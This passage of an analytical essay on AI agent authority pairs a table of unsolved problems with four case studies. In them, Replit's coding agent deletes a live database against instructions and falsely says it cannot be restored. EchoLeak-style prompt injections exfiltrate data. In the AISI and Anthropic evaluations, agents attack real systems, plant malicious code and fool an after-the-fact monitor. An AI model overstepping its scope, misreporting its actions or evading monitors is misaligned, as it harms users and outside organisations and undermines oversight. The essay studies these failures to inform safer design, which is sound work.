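| Prompt injection in general | Unsolved | No known method makes a model reliably ignore hostile instructions. |
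| Forbidden conclusions from permitted data | Unsolved | No general rule separates harmful combinations from useful ones. |
| Deriving an exact scope from a loose request | Unsolved | The request often omits the limits. |
| Authority that outlasts its purpose | Mixed | Expiry dates are available, but software often can't detect that a purpose has ended. |
| Work that continues after revocation | Mixed | A service can refuse late actions, but nobody has shown how to account for every service involved. |
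| A model that ignores a clear limit | Mixed | Training doesn't prevent it, but outside controls can often contain it. |

Missing scopes, borrowed identities and absent records are therefore mostly design choices, but not every problem with an agent's authority is. Which problems count as design choices can also change. For example, if a reliable defence against prompt injection appeared, leaving it out would become a choice.

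Real incidents usually involve several of these gaps at once, so it helps to ask which safeguards were missing and whether each would have changed the outcome.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Replit hosts both the agent and the finished software. Lemkin told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, although a rollback recovered it. Lemkin published the exchange on X.

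Lemkin had stated the agent's scope only in the conversation. The agent still had permission to change live data, so no control outside the model prevented its mistake from affecting the database. Either credentials limited to a development copy or an approval gate on deletions would have prevented the loss.

Giving the agent a separate identity would not have helped if that identity had the same access. An authorisation record would have shown that nobody approved the deletion, but Lemkin's published conversation already showed this. A record could have prevented the deletion only if the software had required an approval entry before running the command.

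Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Within days, the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. The earlier lack of separation was a design choice. There is no sign that an access check had failed, and software teams had kept development and live data apart long before agents existed. Still, there is some reason to call the change a patch for a vulnerability if the standard is what a customer could rely on. The model's disregard for the instruction was part of an unsolved problem, but Replit did not have to solve that problem to protect the data.

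### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. The security firm Aim Security found that an email from an outsider could make Copilot retrieve confidential information and send it out without the user clicking on anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no customer who had been attacked this way.

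This is the clearest vulnerability of the four cases. It has a CVE number. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public copy of the entry, classifies it as injection and lists only a hosted service as affected, so Microsoft could repair it on its own servers.

The repair closed one route, but the conditions behind the flaw are common: an agent reads text from strangers, has access to confidential data and can send information out. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. Researchers reported it in June 2025, the month the EchoLeak entry appeared, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was no evidence of a public campaign against users in that case either. Two companies had independently built the same combination into their products, which suggests that patches alone will not prevent similar flaws.

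The scope lacked an enforced limit on where information could go. Such a limit would probably have stopped the leak, because the attack depended on an open path to the outside. A PCAS rule against sending out anything that depends on both untrusted content and secrets would also have worked.

Better delegation would have reduced the damage but not prevented it. If Copilot had received access only to the files each request needed, the email could have exposed less data. A delegation token naming both the user and Copilot would have made no difference, since Copilot was entitled to read the data. A record could have helped Microsoft find out what data had left, but it would not have shown a missing approval, because the design did not require one.

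EchoLeak was a vulnerability, but giving an agent all three abilities without a control between them is a design choice. The underlying problem, that the model tends to follow instructions in the material it reads, is unsolved.

### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models before release, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find hidden data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of these runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

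Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 attempts (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 attempts (3%). AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and none escaped from its sandbox. The programmer Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted network access and found the attacks unsurprising under those conditions. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure, in which an agent exceeds its task using access it already has, and contrasts it with a containment failure, in which an agent defeats a security control. A containment failure had occurred earlier in the summer,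 when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

Accounts differ on how fully the agents' scope was defined. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post, reports that the prompt named the networks in and out of scope but gave no rules for using the public internet. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the agents were not "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". Schneier believes the agents found a loophole, but they broke the rules if a list of permitted targets excludes everything else, as most human testers would assume.

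An enforced scope would very likely have changed the outcome. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had a working alternative and knew what running it required. Open access was a design choice that had been an acceptable risk with earlier models but became unsafe as models improved, and AISI admits that it didn't reassess that risk quickly enough. A list of permitted sites would not have been enough, because agents may have to download tools from the same sites where they could open accounts and post messages. The control would also have had to limit what agents could do on those sites.

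Delegation would have made little difference because the agents created their own accounts, and websites with open registration don't check who authorised a visitor.

AISI had good enough records of what the agents did to review every run and catalogue the actions. But the behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Monitoring each run live could have limited the damage much earlier, while a more detailed record would only have made the later investigation easier.

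Some prompts in this case also contained an error that made the task seem impossible without leaving the permitted scope. Correcting them would have removed some of the pressure on the agents, but it would not have been enough, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Internet access was deliberate in AISI's test but accidental in Anthropic's, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. Claude models were doing security exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computer. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration at an outside partner gave them one, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

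Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three cases found in a review of 141,006 runs. A later search found a fourth, from January. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

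At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. None of the prompts had stated which systems were in scope, and Anthropic thought that a clear statement would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In September, Anthropic (2026) revised its view and concluded that the models had recklessly pursued the task and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown individual pieces of this evidence, they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly made that judgement about only about 1% during the incident.

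Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with added information about scope or authority, which gives unusually direct evidence on whether a missing scope affected the outcome.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Replays in which the model held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the scope, three turns earlier | 40% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, immediately before | 90% |
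| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | 33% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system forbidding access | 77% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 100% |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so further evidence of that had little effect, but it did respond to information about authority. When asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of samples. When then asked who had given permission and whether that covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it had no permission. For this model, a stated scope might well have prevented the attack, and a check that required a named grant for each new target might have too.

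Mythos 5 was much less responsive. The reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, and the original run lasted almost 1,900 actions. But the replays started partway through the run, when the model had already committed to a course of action, so they don't show how it would have behaved with a clear scope from the start.

In a simulation, Anthropic gave models a stated scope and a task that they could complete only by going outside it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary conditions, because the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models also believed that the situation was at least partly fake. Even so, the results are strong evidence that a written scope is not enough if software doesn't enforce it.

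A stopping rule was also missing, and it might have helped more than a list of targets. One model, an internal research version, began attacking other systems after its own target had shut down. When Anthropic replayed this point with an instruction that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, the model stopped within four turns every time. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 found it could no longer reach its target and tried to end the task, but another misconfiguration prevented the command from working. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the run and also broke into outside systems.

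Delegation played a small part because the models mostly used passwords and other credentials they found. Narrower tokens from Anthropic would not have affected those credentials.

Records existed, but nobody had examined them closely enough. Anthropic found the January incident in August, and the two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Live checks on each action would have been more useful, though they vary in quality. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's auto mode classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. A monitor that reviewed runs afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's stated belief that everything was simulated. When the model's reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half. This supports the decision to withhold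 the agent's explanations from the auto mode classifier.

The incidents therefore had causes of all three kinds. The open connection departed from the specification, and closing it was a fix even though no attacker had been involved. Leaving the scope out of the prompt was a design choice that a few more sentences would have avoided. The models' recklessness is unsolved, since the newer versions still showed it in simulations.

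Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the partner had isolated the exercises from the internet as intended. That is almost certainly right, because the models reached every victim through the internet connection. A single wrong setting was therefore enough to expose outsiders to the models' behaviour. A second enforced limit, such as a list of permitted network addresses that the partner did not control, could have contained the mistake even if the models were no more careful.
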